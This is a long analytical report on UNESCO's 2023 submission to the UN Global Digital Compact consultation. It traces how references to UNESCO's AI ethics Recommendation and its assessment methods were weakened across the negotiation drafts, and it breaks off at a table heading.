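# UNESCO's submission to the UN Global Digital Compact consultation

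## The Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's standard on AI ethics

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence. UN member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a longer declaration on international cooperation. Seventeen months earlier, while the UN was still collecting ideas for the text, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, submitted its proposals. It wanted governments to regulate AI in line with the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), a standard UNESCO's members had adopted in November 2021. The Compact mentions the Recommendation but does not commit states to following it.

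### From the first proposal to the first draft

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. He wanted governments, companies and civil society to agree on shared principles for an "open, free and secure digital future" at a summit in September 2024. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* gives a running record of the stages in between.

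The office of Guterres's technology envoy held a public consultation, open to anyone, that closed on 30 April 2023. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists more than 170 papers. The United States, China and Cuba each sent one, as did Google, Meta, the LEGO Group, Amnesty International, several private individuals and more than a dozen UN bodies. UNESCO's paper, dated April 2023, is among them. Submissions would be heard, but the member states alone would decide what went into the Compact.

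In May 2023, after UNESCO had written its submission, Guterres published his own outline in the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). He complained that an AI chatbot reaches the market more easily than a soft toy, and that governments constantly lag behind the private firms whose technology they are supposed to regulate. On AI, he proposed a high-level advisory body and more expertise for public regulators.

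Two ambassadors, the co-facilitators, ran the talks between states. They came from Rwanda and Sweden at first, and from Sweden and Zambia from October 2023. Between March and June 2023, the co-facilitators held eight thematic sessions, one of them on AI and other emerging technologies. In September, they reported that the Compact should not duplicate existing forums and processes. This suited UNESCO, which already had a standard on AI ethics. The co-facilitators accepted further written input until 8 March 2024 and published the first full text, the zero draft, on 1 April. Member states negotiated over that draft and later versions until the summit.

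This timeline makes the submission's influence hard to prove. UNESCO and the governments that supported its standard had several chances to shape the Compact after April 2023, so wording that matches the submission may have come from another source.

### What the two texts oblige states to do

Neither the Compact nor the Recommendation is a treaty, and a state that ignores either breaks no international obligation.

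UNESCO's members can adopt conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which are not binding. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments*, a guide to the agency's education standards, nevertheless describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations. UNESCO can do little to make states comply, because its constitution, reproduced by the legal site Justia, bars it from intervening in matters that are essentially within its members' domestic jurisdiction. The constitution does require members to submit each recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it.

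In its opening resolution, UNESCO (2021) recommends that states apply the Recommendation's provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislative or other measures they need. The Compact is also voluntary, so even a promise in it to follow the Recommendation would not have been legally binding. Such a promise could still have had political weight, particularly for the United States, which was outside UNESCO when the agency's members adopted the Recommendation.

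### What is in the Recommendation

All 193 member states adopted the standard by acclamation on 23 November 2021, according to a short summary for policymakers by UNESCO (2023). The drafters chose not to define AI because they thought any definition would become outdated. Instead, the standard covers systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", at every stage from research to disassembly.

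UNESCO's standard begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these values more concrete. The use of AI should be proportionate to a legitimate aim and do no harm. AI should be safe and secure, fair, sustainable, and respectful of privacy. Humans should oversee it, its workings should be transparent and explainable, and a person or organisation should always be responsible for it. The public should understand it, and many kinds of stakeholders should help govern it.

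Most of the text consists of requests to governments in eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health. Some requests concern ordinary legislative work, such as clarifying who is liable when an AI system causes damage. Others are more unusual, such as the request for guidelines on human-robot interaction that give particular attention to toy and companion robots.

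The best-known provision says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring is the practice of rating people on their general conduct and treating them accordingly. The provision is weaker than a ban, although the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported it as one and UNESCO's officials have used similar language. The verb is "should", the text defines neither practice, and states apply the whole document voluntarily. A government that runs extensive camera surveillance can therefore endorse the provision and deny that it covers those cameras.

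Several less famous provisions are firm too:

- Where a decision is hard to reverse, or is a matter of life and death, a human should make the final determination.
- States should not give AI systems legal personality, and ultimate responsibility "must always lie with natural or legal persons".
- Public authorities should assess the AI systems they use or plan to use, and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations.
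- People should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with an AI system that imitates a living being, to refuse, and to ask for a human.
- Where an AI method does disproportionate damage to the environment, states should see that nobody uses it.

The provisions on legal personality and on public authorities are probably the most useful of these, because each describes a government action that outsiders can check. For example, they can check whether a legislature has granted AI systems legal personality. Much of the rest, such as the call to promote social justice, is less specific and therefore harder to check.

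### How a Readiness Assessment works

Under the Recommendation, UNESCO also had to develop one method for measuring how prepared a country is to apply the text (the Readiness Assessment) and another for examining the likely harms and benefits of a particular AI system (the Ethical Impact Assessment). It launched both in Prague in December 2022.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questionnaire and a model work plan. A government asks for an assessment, or UNESCO's field offices propose one. UNESCO then secures high-level political backing, so that ministries will share their records, and sets up a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. An independent consultant or research organisation does most of the research. After a launch event and training, the team works through questions under five headings: legal, social and cultural,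 scientific and educational, economic, and technical.

Many of the questions are pointed, such as whether the national AI strategy has a budget, whether it requires an impact assessment before deployment in certain fields, and whether anyone has tested how well the country's AI law works. Others require figures, such as the share of people with electricity or the number of data centres per head, and UNESCO fills in some of these beforehand from public datasets. A workshop halfway through deals with the gaps. At a closing workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider audience, and UNESCO then publishes the final version with a roadmap of suggested reforms. The country may repeat the assessment later to measure its progress. UNESCO insists that it does not mean to rank countries.

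In Chile, for example, the assessment found that ministries coordinated poorly on data quality and governance, so agencies could not share information quickly and securely, as UNESCO (2025) reported in a paper for a UN commission on science and technology. Chile also had no policy on AI and the environment, and knew little about how AI affected children, women and sexual minorities. According to the summary on the Chilean site indicelatam.cl, the final report recommended prioritising laws on data protection and cybersecurity, evaluating AI's effects on culture and the environment, retraining workers, and creating a specialised body to oversee AI policy. Unlike the four values, these recommendations are specific enough for a Chilean legislator to act on, though Chile could choose whether to do so.

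### How an Ethical Impact Assessment works

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it on their own products. For example, if a ministry wants software that selects benefit claims for investigation, its officials begin by describing the system and the problem it should solve, and stating whether the people it affects can opt out or challenge a result.

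The officials then screen the project for proportionality. They consider whether the ministry could do the job without an algorithm or with a simpler one, whether somebody could adapt the software for social scoring or mass surveillance, and whether its errors would be hard to undo. They also record who has the final say over the project and plan how to consult the people it will affect, paying attention to those with the least power over its design.

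They go through the Recommendation's principles only after this. Under fairness, for example, they state whether anyone has tested the algorithm on different groups and whether its accuracy varied. They list the harms they can foresee and rate each one for gravity (from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"), reach, likelihood, and how easily the ministry could fix it. For each harm, they write down the existing safeguards, what more they need, and the extreme cases in which they would stop the system immediately.

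A ministry will not know all the answers, particularly about training data. UNESCO suggests that the ministry ask bidders the open questions and consider their replies when choosing a supplier. Officials should start the form while the system is being designed and return to it regularly once the system is in use.

The obvious weakness is that the ministry assesses a system it wants to buy and relies partly on information from the vendor. Outsiders could check the assessment if it were published, but UNESCO only encourages governments to publish it.

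### Uptake, and the case against the Recommendation

The latest count is from November 2025, when UNESCO described the Readiness Assessment as "currently being implemented in over 70 countries". The figure cited in 2024 was over 50 countries, according to *WSIS Action Line C10*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, but it covered work on the Recommendation through either method. More assessments have come out since. *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (Digital Watch, 2026) reported that India's was released at a summit in 2026 and drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations.

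Seventy countries is a respectable total for a voluntary exercise, but it includes some that have only begun, and it does not show how many changed a law as a result. Outside funding has also played a large part. The McGovern Foundation, a US charity, has paid for assessments in 15 countries and Japan for 24, and the European Commission is supporting work in 18. If those lists do not overlap, the three donors account for 57 countries. A country can also be assessed when it has little AI policy in place. Cambodia, for example, had no finalised national AI strategy, according to the OECD's entry on the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).

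The strongest case against the Recommendation is based on its own wording. It contains some eighty paragraphs of unranked policy requests, so nearly any government can find a few that it already satisfies and call itself compliant. The Recommendation acknowledges that its principles may conflict, as transparency does with privacy, and leaves each conflict to a "contextual assessment". States monitor themselves, "according to their specific conditions", with UNESCO offering help, and nobody can penalise a state that does nothing.

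UNESCO responds that the Recommendation, unlike other international instruments, came with the two assessment methods and chapters on monitoring, which are meant "to ensure real change on the ground". It also sees the Recommendation as the end of the "self-regulatory model", under which companies set their own rules, because governments have now accepted responsibility for setting them. On the text's breadth, UNESCO argues that countries start from very different places and that an assessment identifies where each should begin.

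The answer is a fair one on breadth, since Chile's report turned a sprawling text into a short list of reforms for one country. It does much less to address the complaint about enforcement, because a government that doesn't want a Readiness Assessment need not request one, and a ministry can ignore its Ethical Impact Assessment. UNESCO itself thought the Recommendation was working too slowly and called on governments to speed up on its second anniversary, seven months after the submission to the Compact, as Voice of Nigeria's *UNESCO urges swift global action on AI Ethics implementation* reported.

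## What UNESCO proposed in April 2023

UNESCO's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* follows the consultation's eight themes, which include connecting everyone to the internet, protecting data, dealing with misleading content and regulating AI (the sixth theme). Under each theme, UNESCO listed principles and then actions for governments, companies and others. It put its wishes for the UN system itself in the general comments at the front.

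UNESCO took most of the principles from its own earlier texts, and many of the actions it proposed were requests for others to use those texts.

### The ROAM principles

For the internet as a whole, UNESCO relied on the ROAM principles, which its General Conference, the assembly of its member states, endorsed in 2015. Under these principles, the internet should be based on human Rights, Open, Accessible to all and governed by Multiple stakeholders. Openness covers markets as well as technical standards, so UNESCO objected to "walled gardens" built on incompatible technologies. Accessibility depends on whether people can afford a connection and have the skills to use it. Under the last principle, companies, civil society, engineers and academics take part in decisions alongside governments.

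Alongside these principles, UNESCO asked governments to refrain from internet shutdowns and prior censorship "under the guise of combatting disinformation", and to consider requiring internet and mobile providers to offer cheap, simple plans for education. A legislator could turn the request about education plans into a bill, but few of the requests on AI are as concrete.

### The theme on regulating AI

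The principles under this theme are the Recommendation's ten, from proportionality to multi-stakeholder governance, given by name and without explanation. Eleven actions follow.

UNESCO's most important proposal was that governments regulate AI in line with human rights standards, among which it counted both the Recommendation and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 protects freedom of expression, and the covenant binds the states that have ratified it. UNESCO thus listed its own voluntary text alongside a binding treaty, as if both were the same kind of standard. It did not explicitly ask every country to pass an AI law. It also wanted journalists, scientists, artists and civil society groups to be able to scrutinise what governments do.

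Article 19 is an odd choice for AI in general. If an algorithm wrongly stops someone's benefits, the main issues are fairness and privacy, which other articles of the covenant cover. UNESCO had probably reused wording from its unfinished guidelines for social media and other platforms. The February 2023 draft, *Guidelines for regulating digital platforms*, has the same reference to Article 19 and almost the same list of who should provide scrutiny "in a system of checks and balances". The draft's phrases on open rule-making and funding for regulators also appear in the AI theme.

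Most of the other requests are looser:

| Request | Who would act | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Be transparent and take responsibility for the risks of AI | Governments, for systems they adopt; developers, along the supply chain and through the life cycle | No rule for dividing liability between them |
| Offer redress, appoint AI ethics officers and let people report harm | Not stated | Identifiable measures, but nothing on the officers' powers or on who receives the reports |
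| Measure AI's effect on the environment and set guidelines | Governments | No metric, such as electricity use, and no limit |
| Give data governance a strong place in AI rules | Lawmakers, by implication | No indication of what the rules should contain |
| Make rules openly and on evidence, including statistics broken down by gender | The bodies that write the rules | Clear on the statistics, loose on openness |
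| Give regulators sufficient and independent funding | Governments, by implication | No amount, and no indication of whom the funding should be independent from |
| Fund gender-responsive schemes and put a gender action plan in national digital policy | Governments, by implication | Easy to check, at least for the plan |
| Use Ethical Impact Assessments and Readiness Assessments for monitoring | "Regulatory systems" | Two existing methods, but no timetable and no duty to publish |
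| Teach all citizens the values and skills for ethical use of AI | Governments and "relevant stakeholders" | UNESCO's 2021 guidance on AI and education as the basis, but no target |

UNESCO also wanted AI regulation to reflect how complex AI systems are and how many policy areas they touch. No government would dispute this, and it would be hard to show that one had ignored it.

Outsiders could check whether a country has a gender action plan, has appointed AI ethics officers or has completed a Readiness Assessment, but little else, because UNESCO set no deadlines or targets. The two assessments are also imperfect monitoring tools, since neither gives a regulator independent evidence of how a system behaves in use.

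In places, UNESCO asked for less than its members had already agreed to in the Recommendation. The provision against AI methods that do disproportionate environmental damage became a call for guidelines to "balance any risks". The submission also leaves out the Recommendation's provision against social scoring and mass surveillance, and its rule that a human should make the final decision in matters of life and death.

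### AI in the rest of the submission

On data protection, UNESCO asked companies to follow "internationally recognized standards" on data governance, particularly when they train algorithms, but did not name any. It also wanted users to be able to remove their data from platforms. It did not address data that a company had already used to train a model.

On human rights, UNESCO asked platforms to assess the risks of their operations periodically, including risks specific to women, and to carry out Ethical Impact Assessments. The February draft of the platform guidelines already called for periodic risk assessments in nearly the same words, but the Ethical Impact Assessments were new. These assessments were designed mainly for officials who buy software, and the proposal would have extended them to the largest social media companies. UNESCO also wanted engineers and data scientists to learn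 about human rights during their education and from their professional bodies.

Under the theme on misleading content, UNESCO asked that platforms be open about how people and algorithms moderate posts, and that they eliminate gender bias from both. It mentioned neurotechnology, which records or alters brain activity, once, in a list of technologies that the Compact should reflect, but proposed no rule for it.

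### The Platform Guidelines

UNESCO asked governments to draw on its Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms (the Platform Guidelines) in rules on automated content moderation. The Platform Guidelines were still unfinished, and UNESCO expected to publish them later in 2023.

UNESCO's draft of February 2023 shows what it had in mind. Each country would have at least one independent regulator, and platforms would report to it on how they moderate posts and how their algorithms choose what people see. Platforms would commission outside audits to check whether those algorithms were less accurate or more biased in some languages than in others, and would give the regulator the results. The regulator could demand extra reports, commission an investigation and take enforcement measures against a platform that consistently failed to meet its responsibilities.

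UNESCO limited this power with a rule, repeated in the submission, that regulators should mainly oversee a platform's systems and processes, not single pieces of content. For example, a regulator could ask why a company had too few moderators who spoke a country's main language, but it should not spend its time deciding which posts to delete. Decisions about whether a particular post was legal should follow due process and be open to court review.

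Besides illegal content, the draft targeted "content that risks significant harm to democracy and the enjoyment of human rights", and UNESCO repeated this in its submission. According to the draft's appendix, this meant hate speech, disinformation, misinformation, and content that incites or portrays gender-based violence. Platforms might respond by labelling such posts, showing them to fewer people or cutting off their advertising revenue.

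#### The objections

Free-expression groups had criticized the project since its early drafts. ARTICLE 19 (2023) agreed that regulators should look at systems, but thought the harm category undid much of the benefit, because none of its terms had a clear legal definition and misinformation is often lawful. It also doubted that UNESCO had a mandate to write such a text. In many countries the regulator is not independent, and ARTICLE 19 feared that governments there would use the guidelines to justify silencing critics. The draft also covered messaging apps, which might pressure companies to weaken encryption.

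Groups in Asia made the argument about regulators more concrete. Organisations from across the region expressed "increasing alarm" in a letter published by Open Net (2023). Ancla (2023) reported that 48 groups had petitioned UNESCO to consult at the grassroots, especially with people living under authoritarian governments. The fullest statement was the Southeast Asian Collaborative Policy Network's *UNESCO proposal hurts democracy and the internet by encouraging administrative online censorship* (2023). The network, a coalition of 14 organisations, objected to any system in which officials rather than judges rule on speech. It cited South Korea, where a standards commission had blocked a website with information about medicinal abortion. It also said that platforms in Viet Nam, Indonesia and Thailand could face penalties for failing to remove prohibited content quickly, sometimes within a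 few hours.

#### UNESCO's reply and the final text

Jelassi (2023), the head of UNESCO's communication and information work, replied to some of this after a conference on the draft in Paris. He said the guidelines had "no legal standing" and were neither a model law nor an agreement between governments. Countries would have to adapt them in line with human rights law. UNESCO could also argue that the guidelines would restrain governments that were going to regulate anyway. UN News' *Internet for Trust Conference discusses guidelines for online platforms* reported that, by UNESCO's count, at least 55 countries were already working on rules. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, thought that separate national efforts would fail.

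The Southeast Asian Collaborative Policy Network answered that the safeguards were "non-existent". This was an exaggeration, since even the February draft provided for court review and for regulators free from political pressure. But a government that controls its regulator can adopt the guidelines' powers and ignore the safeguards. UNESCO could not stop it, because the guidelines have no legal standing, which Jelassi had offered as reassurance.

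By July 2023, UNESCO had removed the harm category from the draft, so part of the submission was out of date within about three months. ARTICLE 19 (2023) welcomed the removal but still asked for a pause and a retreat to broad principles. The final version, UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023), refers to "content that could be permissibly restricted under international human rights law". This category is narrower, because under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

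The title now uses "governance" instead of "regulating", and the text presents self-regulation by the industry, shared regulation and regulation by law as options that countries can combine. It says that states should consider regulation by law only where the regulator makes its decisions independently, and that deciding which platforms to cover should not weaken encryption. The text keeps court review and the rule about systems. It also keeps one of the provisions that ARTICLE 19 disliked most, which lets a regulator act against a platform for breaking the platform's own policies, even though those policies often prohibit lawful speech.

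Critics disagreed about the result. Global Partners Digital's *The final text of UNESCO’s Guidelines* (2023) welcomed the change of title as more than semantic and approved of the protection for encryption, which the organisation had lobbied for. Access Now's *UNESCO’s guidelines for governing digital platforms* (2023) also saw an improvement, but warned that the vague language could still help regulators push companies' systems towards censorship. This is a gap in the rule about systems, because a regulator that makes a platform show fewer people a whole class of posts can suppress far more speech than one that orders a single deletion. The limits on what states may restrict are therefore at least as important as that rule.

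It did not help that UNESCO's press release for the final text, *Online disinformation*, announced an "action plan to regulate social media platforms", though Azoulay said in it that restricting speech "would be a terrible solution". In the *Pretoria Proposition for Action on Digital Platform Governance* (2026), a group of regulators nevertheless pledged to advance the principles of the Platform Guidelines.

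### A request about the UN itself

UNESCO stated its own interests most clearly in the general comments at the front of the submission. It wrote that the existing mandates of UN organisations "must become the key anchor of digital initiatives". It also said that the Compact should build on forums and activities that already worked, without duplicating them, and that any new effort should complement the UN's existing work. UNESCO described itself as a "thought-leader, standard setter and capacity developer" that could advise on the Compact before states adopted it.

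This request had a fair practical justification, since small countries struggle to send experts to every forum. But UNESCO did not explain what should happen when mandates overlap, as they do on AI. The UN's list of contributions includes papers from ITU, the UN human rights office and the UN Development Programme, and each of these bodies could claim part of the subject.

### What UNESCO left out

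UNESCO did not propose a scientific panel to assess AI, a global dialogue on governing it or a fund to help poorer countries build it. Negotiators took up all three ideas in 2024. UNESCO's comments on duplication may explain why it left them out, but they do not show that it opposed them, because it accepted that the Compact might create new efforts.

UNESCO also didn't propose anything specific to the most capable AI models, such as safety tests before release or a duty to report very large training runs. These models were already getting public attention. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that same month the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sent its own paper to the consultation. UNESCO came closest when it asked developers to take responsibility throughout the supply chain and the life cycle, which would apply to a company training the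 world's most powerful model on the same terms as a company making a spam filter.

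## How the wording on UNESCO changed during the negotiations

On 29 February 2024, a month before the zero draft, states discussed an outline of the Compact. Its AI chapter was a placeholder because other UN talks on the subject were still going on, according to Digital Watch.

States wanted different things from that chapter. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) records that the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. Japan wanted the Compact to reflect the work of many actors, and Russia disputed any urgent need for supranational bodies to regulate AI. States agreed more about institutions in general. The G77, the EU, the United States, India, Russia and others all wanted to build on existing bodies or avoid duplicating them, much as UNESCO had in its submission. Few of them seem to have had UNESCO in mind,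 though. The summary, which isn't exhaustive, lists five countries or groups that brought up ITU in this context and only two, the Baltic States and Portugal, that brought up UNESCO.

UNESCO therefore did better in the zero draft of 1 April than these statements would suggest. Chola Milambo, the Zambian co-facilitator, presented the AI chapter four days later. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), Milambo said its proposals drew on a General Assembly resolution on AI, the work of the Secretary-General's advisory body and the input the two ambassadors had received, but did not explain why the Recommendation was in the text. Anna-Karin Eneström, the Swedish co-facilitator, said the two of them had tried to limit references to existing initiatives, so they presumably had a reason to include this one. The reason may have been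 UNESCO's submission, or it may have been that the Recommendation was easy to cite because nearly every state in the negotiations had already adopted it at UNESCO.

### From "adhere to" to "taking into account"

The co-facilitators softened the clause on the Recommendation twice in three months. Digital Watch reproduces the zero draft and rev.1, the UN published rev.2, and *GDC Rev 3* (United Nations, 2024) contains the text of rev.3.

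| Draft | Wording | What a state would promise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April, paragraph 43 | States "commit to adhere to" the Recommendation | To follow it |
| Rev.1, 15 May, paragraph 49 | States pursue AI's benefits and reduce its risks "in full respect of" international law and "voluntary instruments such as" the Recommendation | To respect it, as one example of a voluntary text |
| Rev.2, 26 June, paragraph 50 | States do so in full respect of international law, "taking into account other relevant frameworks such as" the Recommendation | To consider it |
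| Rev.3, 11 July, paragraph 51 | The same as rev.2 | To consider it |

Suppose a government wants to give AI systems legal personality, which the Recommendation advises against. Under the zero draft, a bill to do this would have broken a promise to other states. Under rev.1, critics could have made nearly the same complaint, because "full respect" grammatically covers the voluntary instruments as well as the law. But the government could have replied that it can respect a voluntary text without following all of it. Under rev.2, the government would only need to show that it had considered the Recommendation before rejecting its advice.

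None of these versions would have been legally binding, but they differ in how easily another government or a domestic campaign group could accuse a state of breaking a commitment.

Even "adhere to" was weaker than it sounds, because the Recommendation is voluntary and a government could have claimed to adhere to it while declining particular provisions. Still, the zero draft probably gave UNESCO more than it had requested. UNESCO had asked for AI regulation in line with the Recommendation, but a promise to adhere to the whole text would also have covered the Recommendation's provisions on culture, education and research, many of which have little to do with regulation.

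The wording of rev.2 lasted. It is in rev.3, and the adopted Compact keeps it.

### The assessment methods

In the zero draft, states would have increased AI capacity-building through existing efforts "such as" ITU's AI for Good conference, UNESCO's Readiness Assessment and the digital health initiatives of the World Health Organization (WHO). In rev.1, the co-facilitators added UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment and replaced "such as" with "especially". Rev.1 thus gave more weight to UNESCO's two assessment methods but less to the Recommendation, so it is hard to see the draft as a general retreat from UNESCO's work.

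Six weeks later, in rev.2, the co-facilitators removed both methods and had states use "existing UN and multistakeholder mechanisms" to build capacity. They also removed ITU's conference and WHO's initiatives from the same paragraph, so UNESCO was not singled out. ITU's summit remained elsewhere in rev.2 as a possible venue for a dialogue on AI governance, but it was gone from that passage in rev.3.

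A government can still count a Readiness Assessment as one of these existing mechanisms. But UNESCO lost the endorsement, which would have helped its staff when they asked ministries to take part or donors to pay.

Neither early draft gave UNESCO exactly what it wanted. UNESCO had proposed the methods as tools for monitoring AI, but the co-facilitators listed them as help for countries that lack expertise. Monitoring normally continues even when the results are unwelcome, while a government can stop receiving help whenever it likes.

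The chapter on the digital economy had a separate commitment to national digital readiness assessments. Rev.2 loosened this to a promise of "national and regional assessments" of gaps in digital transformation. A state could perhaps use UNESCO's method to keep that promise, but the paragraph is not about AI and has no link to UNESCO.

UNESCO also kept a general role. In every draft up to rev.3, states ask UNESCO, ITU and the UN's trade and development bodies to support the Compact's implementation. This was closer to UNESCO's request that digital work build on existing UN mandates, but it does not settle which of the four agencies should lead on AI.

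### Why the Recommendation may have survived

The zero draft's chapter on data named several other organisations' rules. States would have drawn on privacy guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on two regional texts, the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In rev.1, the co-facilitators replaced all of these with "existing international and regional guidelines". Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) noted that they also deleted a commitment to "Data Free Flow with Trust", a concept that Japan promotes. Rev.1 also removed the strong verb used with the Recommendation but still mentioned the Recommendation by name.

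This comparison is modest evidence that the Recommendation had support, since the co-facilitators could have removed it too if they had wanted to remove every outside standard in May.

But the texts they cut also differ from the Recommendation in who agreed to them. The EU's regulation is the law of one bloc, and an African or Asian government might reasonably object to a global agreement that treats it as a model, whereas almost all the states in the negotiations had adopted the Recommendation. Other UN texts also stayed in, including the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was added in rev.1. The NETmundial principles on internet governance, which came from a 2014 conference in Brazil outside the UN, appeared in rev.2 but were gone by rev.3. A preference for UN texts explains this pattern at least as well as successful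 lobbying by UNESCO does.

### Gains and losses in substance

A state can follow much of the Recommendation without mentioning it, so the rest of the AI chapter matters too. There, the co-facilitators moved towards UNESCO's positions on some points and away from them on others.

The clearest gain came in rev.2, where states would work to make AI systems more transparent and accountable and to keep them under "robust human oversight". All three aims are among the Recommendation's principles. Rev.1 already had a general principle on human oversight of technology, but rev.2 made oversight a specific aim for AI. It also added a commitment to AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity throughout their life cycle, which suits an agency for education and culture. Rev.1 had asked states to address possible harms of digital technology only to labour and employment, and the co-facilitators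 added harms to the environment.

These additions may not be due to UNESCO, because states had asked for similar things. In February, the Baltic States asked for AI to be transparent and under human control, while Portugal, Mexico and a group of Portuguese-speaking countries asked for support for local languages in new technologies, including AI. UNESCO may have encouraged some of these states, but their requests would explain the new wording even if it had not.

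There were losses in the same months:

- The zero draft had a principle that AI should be "reliable, explainable and inclusive". The co-facilitators dropped the phrase from that principle in rev.1, although explainability is part of the Recommendation.
- The zero draft and rev.1 called for AI standards that uphold gender equality, along with safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. In rev.2 gender equality is missing from the list.
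- Up to rev.2, the fifth objective covered emerging technologies, including AI. In rev.3 it covers AI alone.

The second loss was limited, because gender equality remained one of the Compact's general principles and the paragraph on AI standards kept its reference to the fifth Sustainable Development Goal, which is about gender equality. It was still a setback for UNESCO, which had asked for attention to gender throughout its submission. The paragraph was addressed to the organisations that write technical standards, and an engineer on a standards committee is more likely to act on a request made directly to that committee than on a principle many pages earlier.

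The narrower fifth objective mattered less to UNESCO because its submission had concentrated on AI. But the submission had also listed neurotechnology among the technologies the Compact should reflect, and rev.3 left no obvious chapter for it. The general principles still mentioned emerging technologies.

### The dispute over new bodies

The public arguments were mostly about institutions, human rights and control of the internet. The main AI proposals, all in the co-facilitators' zero draft, were a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a fund. On 5 April, Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, called the AI proposals "a good basis". Other delegations worried that new bodies would duplicate existing ones.

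The co-facilitators reduced the proposals step by step. Under the zero draft, the panel would have reported every six months and given early warnings. Under rev.2, it would have reported once a year, and rev.3 set no schedule. The fund had a target of 100 million dollars in the first two texts and no figure in rev.2. By rev.3, the co-facilitators had replaced the fund with a request to the Secretary-General for ideas on financing.

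The EU had publicly opposed the fund on 1 July, when its ambassador said in the *EU Statement* (2024) that the fund would divert scarce money from existing instruments. The ambassador also welcomed the softer language on new bodies and regretted weaker references to human rights, but did not mention the Recommendation or UNESCO's assessment methods. This omission suggests that the clause was not among the EU's first concerns, though it doesn't prove indifference, because the EU was still studying rev.2.

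This resistance to new UN bodies helped UNESCO in one respect, because UNESCO had also warned against duplication. It is less clear that the resistance helped the Recommendation, since a government that opposes new UN bodies may also prefer not to follow UNESCO's existing standard.

### After rev.3

The co-facilitators tried to finish the negotiations in July with a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. States received rev.3 on 12 July and had 72 hours to object, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) gives the deadline as 3 p.m. on 16 July and complains that the draft, unlike earlier drafts, was still not public three days later.

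Many states objected. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) names the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, and a message in Sajjad's (2024) email thread, *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, adds India, Russia and the United Kingdom. Because there were so many objectors and they disagreed among themselves on other matters, the list provides very little evidence about any single clause.

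A fourth revision, rev.4, followed in late August, again under a silence procedure. Russia and members of the G77, including India, Eritrea and Iran, broke the silence. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reported that they mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. The co-facilitators had already weakened the passage on shutdowns in rev.4 by removing the principles of necessity and proportionality, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024).

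The United Nations lists official drafts only up to rev.3, and rev.4 reached outsiders through unofficial copies. An early reader of rev.4, in a message that Paul (2024) answered, found that it kept the AI panel and the annual dialogue. In *Latest on GDC*, Alexander (2024) shared the next version, dated 6 September, with an internet governance mailing list. A US State Department official replied that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs since rev.4. Another subscriber said the changes were weaker language on shutdowns and one word elsewhere.

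Neither change concerned the Recommendation. Because rev.3 and the adopted Compact have the same wording on it, rev.4 almost certainly had that wording too. According to DNSRF, negotiators under a silence procedure reopen only the passages that somebody objects to. If any state objected to the clause in July or August, it did not get the wording changed.

The Compact remained contentious to the end. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) describes a last-minute Russian amendment to the Pact for the Future. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China* reports that Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact.

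### Who asked for the softer wording

No known public record shows who asked the co-facilitators to replace "adhere to" or to remove the assessment methods. Digital Watch's list of changes in rev.1 does not mention the clause, and neither does its list for the next draft, *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024). Delegations sent their written comments on the February outline through a UN portal for diplomats, and from July the negotiations took place behind closed doors.

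UNESCO's own role is just as unclear. UNESCO's *Second IGF 2024 Open Consultations* (2024) reports that on 26 June, the day rev.2 came out, the organization told a planning meeting for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, that it continued to "actively contribute" to talks on the Compact. UNESCO was evidently involved, but the statement does not show what it asked for or whether it resisted the changes.

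The wording on UNESCO first softened between 1 April and 15 May, when states were giving their first detailed comments, and softened again by 26 June. The objections that broke the silence procedure in July and August came too late to have caused either change.

The drafts do not show why the verb was weakened. A government may have refused to promise adherence to a text it had accepted as voluntary, or the co-facilitators may have anticipated such a refusal. A lawyer may have disliked a non-binding agreement that seemed to make another one more binding. UNESCO's supporters may even have offered the weaker verb to keep the Recommendation in the text. Only the delegations' comments or a participant's account could show which explanation is right.

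## The adopted Compact compared with UNESCO's proposals

The clause on the Recommendation addresses only one of UNESCO's requests. The table compares UNESCO's main requests, on AI and related subjects, with the paragraphs of the adopted Compact.

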